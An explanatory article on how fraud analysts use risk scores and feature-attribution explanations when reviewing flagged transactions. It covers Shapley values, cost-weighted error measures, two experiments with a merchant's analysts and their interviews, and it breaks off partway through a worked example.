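# How explanations shape fraud analysts' trust and reliance when they review flagged transactions

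## How a flagged transaction is reviewed and what an explanation shows

Banks, card companies and online shops use software to look for fraud in the payments they handle. In many of these systems, a machine-learning model, trained on past payments to find statistical patterns, gives each new payment a risk score that estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent. The software approves payments with low scores and declines those with very high ones. It flags the uncertain payments in between for a fraud analyst, who decides what happens to them.

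Analysts often see the score alongside an explanation, which is some information about why the model gave that score. The people who build these displays hope that explanations will help analysts decide faster or more accurately. That depends on whether analysts act on the explanation, check it against the rest of the order, or learn to skip it, and direct evidence about working analysts is scarce. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, ran the central experiment with three professional analysts and interviewed them afterwards. These were all the analysts available for this work, which was reviewing orders for one large online merchant. Their answers describe that workplace in some detail, and others may differ.

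### From score to decision

Suppose a customer orders a $640 camera from this merchant. The merchant's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it scores the order between 0 and 1000 based on its details. The software automatically approves orders that score under 500 (82.1% of all transactions) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). The camera order scores 560, which puts it in the review band, the range from 500 to 617 that the merchant leaves to analysts. This band holds the remaining transactions, a little under 15%. The merchant's own rules also send some orders outside the band to review, and these make up 6.2% of the 231,362 transactions in the dataset.

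The analyst's screen shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or customer account. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they use these details to build a mental picture of the purchase before they approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst. The senior analyst may research the customer or call them, and will very probably reach the right answer. The researchers estimated that a senior review takes ten minutes, while the average review in their experiment took between 51 and 79 seconds.

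Approving a fraud and declining an honest order do not cost the same. If the analyst approves a fraudulent order, the real cardholder disputes the charge, and the merchant returns the money, loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. A reputation for lax checks can also attract more fraud and bring penalties from processors. After consulting the analysts, the researchers set the whole cost at three times the value of the order. (They list this number as −3, but their formula adds it to the losses, so it only works as a positive 3.)

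If the analyst declines an honest order, the customer may pay with another card or give up. The researchers had no data on how often each happens, so they assumed even odds. They also assumed a 10% chance that the customer leaves for good, and valued a customer's future business at three times the current order. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. The study's main measure, Percent Dollar Regret, is the sum of both kinds of loss divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would bring.

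For a $100 order, this means a missed fraud costs $300 and a wrongful decline costs $80. Leaving escalation aside, an analyst minimizes expected losses by declining when the probability of fraud *p* satisfies 300*p* > 80(1 − *p*), or above roughly 21%. About 15% of the orders in the experiment were fraudulent, which the researchers say is the actual rate. The sensible default is therefore to approve, and the analyst's job is to find the orders where something raises the probability of fraud above that threshold. This conclusion depends heavily on the penalty for missed fraud. The researchers also tried penalties from one to six times the order's value. At six times, the threshold drops to about 12%, which is below the fraud rate, so declining by default would be cheaper.

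In practice, no analyst does this calculation. The three analysts said that managers often tell them what to aim for, and that the target varies by client and season. For example, the expected speed may be different on Black Friday than in an ordinary week.

Reviewing money laundering alerts is slower. A bank's analyst typically looks at a customer's transactions over weeks or months, often across several accounts, and has to write down the reasons for closing the alert or reporting it to the authorities. An explanation could therefore help with both the decision and the written justification, and an extra minute spent reading it matters less. The merchant's analysts did not handle such cases.

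### What the panel contains

The explanations in the merchant study were feature attributions, which list the inputs that moved the model's score and by how much. An input, or feature, might be the order amount or the account's age. The format came from an earlier experiment with the same merchant. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ranked the model's 111 inputs by the size of their contribution, whether up or down, and kept the top six. They replaced technical names with plain descriptions and converted awkward units, such as seconds into days. Inputs that raised the score appeared in red and inputs that lowered it in green.

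Here is a fictional panel for the camera order.

| Input | Value | Effect on score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping address | First used today | +120 | Red |
| Amount compared with this card's usual order | 4 times higher | +95 | Red |
| Age of customer account | 3 years | −60 | Green |
| Distance from internet connection to billing address | 900 km | +55 | Red |
| Orders with this card in the last 24 hours | 4 | +40 | Red |
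| Earlier orders from this email address without a dispute | 11 | −30 | Green |

Suppose the model's average score is 310. The six inputs in the panel add 220 points and the other 105 inputs add 30, for a total of 560. Some systems turn the top lines into reason codes, which are short sentences such as "amount is high for this card".

A red line means that the value shown pushed the score up compared with more typical values. It does not mean that the detail is false or that the customer is a thief. Thieves often use new shipping addresses, but so do people buying presents, and the analyst still has to work out which this customer is.

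### A Shapley value by hand

Figures such as +120 are often Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint payoff fairly among players. When researchers apply it to a model, they treat the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff. The software that does this is called SHAP.

The difficulty it addresses is that an input's effect depends on the other inputs. A large order may be unremarkable for a regular customer at a familiar address and alarming when the address is new. The Shapley value handles this by measuring the input's effect in every possible combination and taking a weighted average:

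$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* keep this order's values and all other inputs take values from a set of reference transactions. The term in square brackets is the change in the average score when input *i* joins the group. The fraction in front weights these changes so that every sequence in which the inputs could join counts equally.

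Take a model with only two inputs, the amount and the shipping address, and suppose it gives these average scores:

- 300 with neither of this order's values
- 360 with this order's amount only
- 400 with this order's address only
- 580 with both

With two inputs, each weight is ½. The amount adds 360 − 300 = 60 points when it comes first and 580 − 400 = 180 when it comes after the address, so its Shapley value is ½ × 60 + ½ × 180 = 120. The address adds 100 points when it comes first and 220 when it comes after the amount, so its Shapley value is 160. The two values sum to 280, the difference between the starting score of 300 and the final score of 580. Shapley values always sum to this difference, which is much of their appeal.

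The example also shows that a panel can hide how inputs interact. On its own, the large amount adds 60 points and the new address adds 100. The remaining 120 points appear only when the two occur together, and the calculation splits them evenly between the inputs. An analyst who sees "+120, amount" could easily conclude that the amount is suspicious in itself, although half of those points depend on the new address.

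With 111 inputs there are more than 10³³ possible groups, so software uses shortcuts. TreeSHAP, the version in the merchant study, uses the structure of decision trees. The attributions also depend on the choice of reference transactions. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, point out that fraud detection has no obvious neutral baseline like the all-black picture that image software can use. Using a public set of card transactions, they explained the same transaction once against normal transactions only and once against frauds only. The switch changed the attributions more for random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks than for simpler models. Two panels for the same order and score can therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly. The Shapley calculation itself also has variants, which *Rethinking XAI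 Evaluation* (2026) compares in a study of 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts.

Other kinds of explanation work differently:

- LIME alters the transaction's values many times, records the resulting scores and fits a simple model to them.
- TreeInterpreter follows the transaction down each decision tree and credits every change in the prediction to the input at that branch.
- A display of similar past cases lists earlier transactions that resemble the current one, with their outcomes.
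- A written summary is a short text, nowadays usually from a language model, that puts the score and its reasons into prose.

### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews decades of work on pilots, plant operators and other people who supervise machines. It treats reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, roughly someone's expectation that a person or machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. For a fraud analyst, trust is the belief that the score or its explanation is dependable, and reliance is whether the analyst's decision follows it. An analyst can trust a panel without using it, or use it without trusting it much.

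In Lee and See's account, experience shapes beliefs, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and circumstances determine whether they do it. An analyst may trust an explanation but have no time to read it, or doubt the score but follow it anyway because the queue is long. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the factors besides trust that affect reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how analysts will handle the next flagged transaction.

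Analysts can err by accepting wrong advice from an AI system or by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. It calls these errors over-reliance and under-reliance, respectively.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst follows the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
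| Analyst goes against the model | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The table fits fraud review less well than it fits most laboratory tasks. It requires a recommendation from the model, but a score of 560, which falls in the review band, is not a recommendation to approve or decline. Anyone counting over-reliance must first choose a cut-off inside the band, and the count depends on that choice. The table also has no row for escalation.

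An analyst who approves an order with a fairly low score may have reached the same view from the customer's history alone. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review address this by asking for a decision before the advice appears and again afterwards, so researchers can see who changed their mind and in which direction. The merchant's analysts made one decision per order, with the score already on the screen. Researchers can count their errors, but when an analyst agreed with the model, the score may have influenced the decision or the analyst may have read the facts the same way independently. On the other hand, these analysts were professionals doing their own job, while 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people or crowd workers.

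### Why more trust is not the aim

Lee and See argue that a person's trust should match what the system can do, a match they call calibration. Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." By this standard, an explanation isn't good just because it raises trust. Their examples show the harm of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and lost the benefits of using them.

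A made-up example that uses the merchant's error costs shows why. The model leans towards approving 100 orders of $100 each, of which 80 are honest and 20 are fraudulent.

| | Honest orders approved | Frauds approved | Correct decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 16 | 68 | $6,080 |
| Explanation that makes the analyst agree more often | 76 | 19 | 77 | $6,020 |
| Explanation that helps the analyst spot the model's errors | 72 | 10 | 82 | $3,640 |

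An explanation that only increases the analyst's agreement with the model raises correct decisions from 68 to 77, which would look like a success in most reports. But it saves the merchant just $60, because the cost of three more missed frauds cancels nearly all the gain from honest orders. With the more discriminating explanation, the analyst agrees with the model 82 times, only two more than originally, and the loss falls by 40%. In a survey, the analyst might well report more trust in the explanation in the middle row.

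Trust can also be more or less specific. Lee and See describe people who trust one function of a system and doubt another, which would often be reasonable in fraud review. An analyst might rely on the score for electronics but distrust it for gift cards, or find the score useful and the panel underneath it useless. A single rating of "trust in the system" would not capture these differences.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

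Whether an explanation deserves trust depends partly on whether it describes the model correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language software, but its terms apply equally well to fraud models. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model is right.

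Suppose the camera order scored 560 mainly because of an unusual browser version, but the panel lists the new shipping address first. Any fraud analyst would find that panel plausible, but it is unfaithful. A faithful panel would list the browser version first, and an experienced analyst might dismiss it as nonsense. The panel would be accurate, but the analyst's doubt about the model might be justified, since a score that depends so much on a browser version may be a poor guide to fraud. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggests that this may be the worst combination. In fraud review, it would hide the model's weakness from the person best placed to notice it.

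This matters in practice because attribution methods often disagree. Jesus and colleagues compared three methods on the same model, using the merchant's orders. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their top six inputs, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%. An analyst who found all three explanations sensible could not tell from that which one was closest to the model's computation.

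*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so tests of an explanation's faithfulness are indirect and rest on differing assumptions. It also warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that produced the output. Written summaries are especially prone to this because the underlying attribution may be unfaithful, and the language model may then misstate it in fluent prose.

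Analysts can check some of the facts listed in an explanation. If the panel lists a new shipping address, for example, they can use the order history to check whether the address is new, but not whether it affected the score.

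## What scores and explanations do to speed, accuracy and cost

Two experiments tested how a risk score and an explanation of it affected this merchant's analysts, and the results seem to conflict. Jesus and colleagues found that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations restored part of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and that explanations slowed them down with no measurable gain. Both experiments used the same three analysts and the same model to score the orders. Four researchers from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, worked on both.

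Most of the conflict concerns the score. On explanations, the results are closer than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

### A sample that was half fraud

Jesus and colleagues sampled 1,300 orders from the review band so that roughly half were fraudulent. The analysts could approve or decline an order but not escalate it. They reviewed 200 orders with only the order's details and history, then 200 with the score added, and then 900 with both the score and an explanation, 300 for each of three explanation methods.

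| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With the score on the screen, the analysts spent 15 seconds less on each order, but their accuracy fell 11 points, to about that of a coin toss. Both changes were statistically significant at the study's threshold of 0.10, which is looser than the usual 0.05, though the drop in accuracy only narrowly met it (p = 0.08).

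Explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points over the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The researchers chose 300 orders per explanation to detect differences of 15 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of this size, or show one by chance. In the published 2024 version of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier experiment's gain as statistically significant. The original paper reports that it was not, and the mistake makes the two experiments' results look more different than they are.

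The share of fraudulent orders also differed between the arms. The published percentages match 92 frauds among 200 orders in the data-only arm and 104 among 196 in the arm with the score. Analysts who approve most orders are less accurate when more of the orders are fraudulent. If half the orders in each arm had been fraudulent, the same error rates would have given accuracies of 60.1% with data only and 52.7% with the score. The difference in fraud share, rather than the score, therefore accounts for about a third of the 11-point loss in accuracy.

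### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy counts a missed $20 fraud and a missed $2,000 fraud as one error each, and counts a wrongly declined customer the same way. Percent Dollar Regret, or PDR, weights each error by its cost. In the notation of Amarasinghe and colleagues, it is

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{honest, declined}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{fraud, approved}} \alpha\, v_i}{\sum_{\text{honest}} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

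where *v* is the value of an order and the Greek letters are the researchers' estimates for this merchant: α = 3 for the cost of a missed fraud, β = 0.5 for the chance of losing a declined purchase, δ = 0.1 for the chance of losing the customer, and λ = 3 for the customer's future business. Customers came back 2.3 times in a year on average, and the researchers rounded λ up to cover later years.

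An honest order that the analyst approves brings in *v* now and an expected 3*v* later, so each honest order adds 4*v* to the denominator. A wrongful decline costs 0.8*v*, and a missed fraud costs 3*v*.

Two analysts can both be 80% accurate and have different PDRs. If each reviews ten purchases of $100, two of them fraudulent, perfect decisions would bring in 8 × $400 = $3,200. An analyst who approves one fraud and declines one honest order loses $300 + $80 = $380, a PDR of 11.9%. An analyst who catches both frauds but declines two honest orders loses $160, a PDR of 5%.

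PDR also depends on the size of the orders. If the missed fraud had been worth $20 instead of $100, the first analyst would have lost $140, and PDR would have fallen from 11.9% to 4.4%.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on money-laundering detection, describes two models. One did nearly three times as well as the other on a standard ranking measure but had 2.6 times the expected cost (€53,529 against €20,459). The ranking measure covers every possible alert threshold, whereas a bank uses only one. At the threshold that fitted the investigators' capacity, the model with the better ranking caught 79.5% of the cases and the other caught 90.9%.

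### The experiment at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the share of fraud at its actual 15%, gave the analysts 500 orders in each arm and let them escalate orders to a senior analyst. The researchers counted every escalated order as a correct decision and added ten minutes to its time for the senior analyst's work.

They also added two placebo arms. In one, the panel showed inputs picked at random from the model's list, and these often looked plausible. In the other, it showed true but irrelevant facts, such as the house number, the last two digits of the card or whether the amount contained a 4. They assigned the red and green colours at random in both arms.

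| What the analysts saw | PDR | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders declined | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
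| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03), almost entirely because analysts declined fewer honest orders. They caught about the same share of frauds as they did without it. PDR fell by 0.6 points, which was not significant. The researchers suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so the score helps them reach the same conclusion sooner. Counting every escalated order as correct also favored the data-only arm, where analysts escalated the most orders.

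None of the three explanation methods significantly changed PDR or accuracy compared with the score alone. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance at this fraud rate, because an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm. If all orders had equal value, that analyst's PDR would be 13.2%, worse than in any arm.

LIME had the highest accuracy but the worst PDR, and differences in order value probably explain much of this. If every order had been worth the same, the error rates in the table would give LIME a PDR of roughly 9.7% and the irrelevant facts roughly 11.2%. The published figures are 11.6% and 9.7%, almost the reverse. The frauds that analysts missed with LIME must have been relatively expensive, so a few large orders can determine which explanation looks best.

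### What the experiment could have missed

The researchers varied the cost weights over a wide range and found no combination that produced a significant difference in PDR between arms. Their choice of weights is therefore unlikely to have hidden an effect, but PDR is still imprecise because an arm of 500 orders contains only about 75 frauds. Even if all orders had equal value, the difference between two arms would have a margin of error of about two points either way (at the 90% level), and unequal values widen it.

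Two points of PDR is a lot of money. For 100 orders of $100, 85 of them legitimate, the possible revenue is $34,000, so one point is worth $340, or $3.40 per order. The largest slowdown from an explanation was 16 seconds, which costs about 13 cents if an analyst's time costs $30 an hour. An explanation that cut PDR by only 0.05 points would save about 17 cents per order, more than the delay costs, but this experiment could not have detected a change that small.

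Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that explanations made things worse, because they slowed analysts down and speed matters to the business. That is right if the queue is full and each extra second delays another order. If the merchant has analysts to spare, the slowdown matters much less than the effect on PDR. The experiment leaves that effect uncertain, but the estimated PDR was higher, and therefore worse, with all three explanation methods than with the score alone.

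### Reading time and escalation time

The mean times in the table include the ten-minute penalty that Amarasinghe and colleagues add to every escalated decision. They attribute a significant part of the gain in speed to the drop in escalations. The penalty adds 600 seconds times the escalation rate to each mean. With data only, for example, it adds 0.059 × 600 = 35.4 seconds, which leaves 43.8 seconds for the analyst's own review.

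| What the analysts saw | Mean time | Escalation penalty | Analyst's own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 35.4 s | 43.8 s |
| Data and score | 51.3 s | 13.2 s | 38.1 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 19.2 s | 48.1 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 16.8 s | 48.8 s |
| With LIME | 57.7 s | 15.6 s | 42.1 s |
| With random inputs | 56.3 s | 7.2 s | 49.1 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 62.2 s | 9.6 s | 52.6 s |

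The score reduced the mean time per order by 27.9 seconds. Analysts' own review time fell by 5.7 seconds, and the other 22.2 came from sending fewer orders to a senior colleague. That second reduction still benefits the merchant if a senior review takes about ten minutes, but a few escalations can change it noticeably, because each one adds 1.2 seconds to the mean in an arm of 500 orders.

More of the delay from explanations was reading time. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds, including ten of the analyst's own time, and TreeInterpreter added 14.3, including 10.7 of the analyst's own. LIME added only four seconds of reading. With TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, analysts spent longer on an order than with no score at all. The overall means don't show this because the penalty raises the data-only arm's mean so much.

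The split also casts doubt on one of the researchers' explanations. Overall, the analysts were faster with random inputs than with TreeSHAP (p = 0.08). They saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, and the researchers suggest that by then the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful panels. But the analysts' own time was about a second longer with random inputs than with TreeSHAP, and longer still with irrelevant facts. If they had stopped reading the panels, it should have dropped back towards the 38 seconds they needed with the score alone. The placebo arms look fast because the analysts escalated so few orders in them.

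### Placebos and confidence

The real explanations did no better than the placebos, which suggests that the content of an explanation did not help analysts decide. PDR was 9.0% with random inputs and 9.7% with irrelevant facts, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% with the real methods. Accuracy was similar across all of them.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the placebo results as similar to those in the other arms, but the analysts caught 29.9% of frauds when shown irrelevant facts, compared with 49.3% when shown the score alone. With about 75 frauds in each arm, a simple test gives p ≈ 0.02, but this is one comparison among dozens, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the analysts caught fewer frauds in each of the five arms with a panel than with the score alone. A panel of irrelevant facts may have distracted them from the evidence or made the order seem harmless.

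The analysts could tell good panels from bad ones. After each order they rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how confident they were in the decision and whether they had enough information to make it. Amarasinghe and colleagues give these shares:

| What the analysts saw | Sure of the decision (5 out of 5) | Information rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% |
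| With TreeSHAP | 27% | 64% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% |
| With LIME | 36% | 68% |
| With random inputs | Similar to the score alone | Well below data only |
| With irrelevant facts | Similar to the score alone | Well below data only |

The researchers show the placebo ratings in a chart, without percentages. Analysts were significantly more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, while the small rise with TreeSHAP was not significant. They were most confident with LIME, which had the worst PDR.

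With the placebos, confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. Analysts rated the information lower than they did with data only, even though they had all the same data plus the score. A poor panel seems to have lowered their opinion of everything else on the screen. Yet they asked for help less often, escalating fewer orders in the placebo arms than in any other.

### The order of the arms and the three analysts

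Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they could not give different people different panels. They assigned orders to the arms at random, and all three analysts worked through the stages in the same sequence, with data first, then the score, then explanations. Jesus and colleagues used the same sequence. Any change over time, such as practice, boredom or a growing habit of approving, is therefore mixed up with the effect of the panel.

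The experiment at the real fraud rate shows signs of such a drift. Approvals rose from 71.7% with data only to 80.8% with the score, and reached about 85.5% in the two placebo arms at the end. Analysts who gradually approve more will decline fewer legitimate orders and catch fewer frauds, whatever the panel shows. The table shows roughly that pattern, so the explanations may have played no part in it.

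The changes in confidence are harder to attribute to drift, because confidence rose with the real explanations and then fell with the placebos, which came last. Familiarity may still account for some of the differences between the three real methods, since confidence was lowest with TreeSHAP, which came first.

Having only three analysts also limits the results. One worked much faster than the others, though all three showed the same pattern across the arms and had similar PDR. A regression that allowed for differences between the analysts and in order value gave almost the same answers: 27.9 seconds saved with the score, 15.9 lost with TreeSHAP and 14.2 lost with TreeInterpreter. This rules out one slow analyst as the cause of the result. It can't show how a fourth analyst would react, and neither could more orders from the same three. The larger group in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* did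 not become more accurate with explanations either.

The analysts also used each panel only briefly and received no feedback on their decisions. In interviews afterwards, they said that in their normal work they regularly hear which orders they got wrong. The results therefore describe the first few hundred orders with a new panel and may not hold after a year of use.

### Why the two experiments disagree

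Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their more realistic design, citing its fraud rate and cost-based measure. The published error rates allow a rough test of both. If the analysts in the half-fraud experiment had made errors at the same rates in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy with SHAP would have been 0.15 × 31.1% + 0.85 × 88.0% = 79.5%. The table shows the same calculation for the other arms and adds PDR, assuming that all orders have the same value.

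| What the analysts saw | Accuracy as published | Accuracy at 15% fraud | PDR at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

Changing only the fraud rate alters one of the main conclusions of Jesus and colleagues. The data-only condition had the highest accuracy in their sample, but at 15% fraud it is less accurate than all three explanation methods, because analysts declined fewer honest orders when they had an explanation and most orders are now honest. On PDR, the data-only condition is about level with SHAP and LIME.

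However, the score alone comes last on every measure, so changing the fraud rate or the cost weights cannot produce the improvement that Amarasinghe and colleagues found. Their result also does not depend on PDR, since the score raised plain accuracy in their experiment too.

The fraud rate may also have changed how the analysts behaved. They were used to a queue that is about 15% fraud, and they seem to have kept to their usual habits when the rate was three times higher. With data only, they declined 25% of orders in the half-fraud sample and 22.4% at the real rate. Given the merchant's costs, declining by default would have been the better policy in the half-fraud sample. Even if all 50 of their declines there had been correct, they would have caught only 54% of the 92 frauds. The low decline rate explains why they caught so few frauds in that experiment, but not why they did worse once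 they saw the score.

There is some indirect evidence that an unusual mix of cases can make people use AI advice less well. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people without medical training diagnosed fictitious patients with help from an AI system. They were worse at telling when to follow its advice when one disease was overrepresented in its training data. The imbalance was in the training data, not in the cases people reviewed, so the parallel with the fraud analysts is loose.

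The option to escalate is another difference, but it probably doesn't explain why the score helped at the real fraud rate. The analysts escalated more often with data only than with the score, and each escalation counted as correct. That should have made the score look less useful, but results were still better with it.

Practice may partly explain the conflict between the two experiments, because the analysts had already completed the first when they started the second and may have learned to use the score better. Their time in the data-only condition fell from 59.5 seconds to 43.8, which is consistent with practice, but escalating hard orders instead of puzzling over them could also explain the drop. Practice within each experiment cannot explain the conflict, because the score condition came after the data-only condition both times and should have benefited both times.

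Chance remains a serious possibility. In the half-fraud experiment, the analysts with the score declined 25.0% of frauds and 19.6% of honest orders. With so few orders, declining at random would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. At the real fraud rate, the same three people with the same kind of score declined 49.3% of frauds and 12.0% of honest orders, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that a score harms accuracy comes from a single arm of 196 orders, in which experienced analysts did barely better than guessing.

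## How analysts judge whether an explanation makes sense

The timings and error rates in the merchant experiment combine results from three analysts who used the explanations differently. After the analysts had reviewed the last orders, Amarasinghe and colleagues asked each of them how the explanations had affected their decisions. One looked at the explanations closely only if they kept matching the analyst's experience. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense. The third read them carefully and double-checked them.

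### The three interviews

The interviews, which the researchers describe as informal discussions, covered how the analysts had approached the experiment, what they had tried to achieve, how they thought the explanations had influenced them, and what a better explanation would look like.

All three said they had played the part of a client's fraud analyst and reviewed the orders as they would real ones, but one found the experiment much less stressful than live work because there were far fewer orders to review in the time. The researchers also concluded that at least some of the analysts had made a special effort to confirm the values in the panel, which they might not have done in production. Both points suggest that analysts paid more attention to the panels in the experiment than they would when working through a busy queue.

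The analysts had tried to be both fast and precise, but they said that in practice their goal depends on the job and the season. Some analysts specialize in high-value or low-value orders, or in one region with its own habits. This specialization affects how they see explanations, because their idea of a normal order comes from the orders they usually review. An explanation panel that looks odd to someone who handles cheap domestic orders may look routine to a colleague who handles expensive ones from abroad.

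Their answers about the explanations amount to three policies for using a panel.

The analyst who wanted explanations to agree with their experience said that explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look. They considered explanations more carefully if the explanations consistently made sense given what they already knew. This policy wastes little time on a panel with a poor record, but the analyst gives the most attention to explanations they would have believed anyway. If they have already noticed the new shipping address, a line about it changes nothing. An explanation is more likely to change a decision when it contains something the analyst had not considered, but under this policy the analyst reads less after a series of surprising explanations.

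The analyst who stopped using explanations said that reviews went much faster without them. In the experiment, analysts spent an average of about 48 seconds of their own time on an order with TreeSHAP and 38 with the score alone, or about 75 orders an hour compared with 94. Ignoring explanations also protects the analyst from misleading ones. But an analyst who rejects explanations after seeing a few may not reconsider, and will not notice if the merchant retrains the model or switches to a better explanation method. The score also stays on the screen, where it can keep influencing decisions without any reasons beside it.

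The analyst who double-checked the explanations expected to get faster if they came to trust them. Double-checking is the slowest policy and the one most likely to reveal factual errors in an explanation panel. The danger comes later, when the analyst starts checking less. Checking less is reasonable if the explanations have proved accurate, but they may only have looked right.

When discussing improvements, analysts often asked for explanations they could easily verify or compare with their own and their team's usual practice.

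### What three conversations can establish

The interviews show that analysts who do the same job for the same merchant can use the same panels in quite different ways. The average effect of showing an explanation may therefore describe none of them well. If one analyst ignores the panel and another spends 20 extra seconds on it, the average is a 10-second slowdown that neither experienced.

The interviews can't show how common each policy is, because they covered only three analysts, who were not randomly sampled. Even in a random sample of three, one analyst following a policy would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The interviews also don't show which policy works best, because the researchers did not compare each analyst's answers with their errors and how long they took. One analyst's claim to work faster without explanations is that analyst's own impression.

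It is also unclear which panels the analysts had in mind, because they had seen five kinds by the time of the interviews, including the two placebos. An analyst who said that explanations did not make sense may have been thinking of the random inputs, which it was right to ignore. In that case, we would learn very little from the remark about how the same analyst treats TreeSHAP.

### Fit with experience as a test

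Analysts can compare an explanation with their experience in a moment, without extra tools. They also catch obvious nonsense this way, as their low ratings in the placebo arms showed.

The test measures plausibility, though, and the same implausible line can appear in the panel for three different reasons. The explanation method may have misdescribed the model, in which case the analyst should ignore the panel but can still use the score. The model may have learned a quirk of its training data, so the analyst should also doubt the score. Or the model may have picked up a real pattern that the analyst has not seen yet, and the line could be the most useful information on the screen.

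Suppose thieves start using leaked passwords to take over old customer accounts, and the panel for one order shows "age of customer account: 6 years" in red. Old accounts have been a good sign throughout the analyst's time there, so the analyst may well dismiss the line as a mistake. But the line may be correct if the merchant has recently retrained its model on orders that include these takeovers.

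Analysts can also recognize a new kind of fraud before the model does, because the model learns only from frauds that someone has already identified. An analyst who heard about the takeovers from a customer yesterday may recognize the next one while the panel still shows the account's age in green, as a reassuring sign. That sign is wrong in this case, even though it fits years of experience.

### One hundred flagged cases

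Whether an analyst should reject unfamiliar explanations depends on how often the model is right when it gives them. Suppose there are 100 flagged cases, and the merchant has set a cut-off inside the review band, so that every score leans towards approving or declining. The explanation looks familiar in 60 cases, and the model is right in 42 of them. The explanation looks unfamiliar in the other 40.

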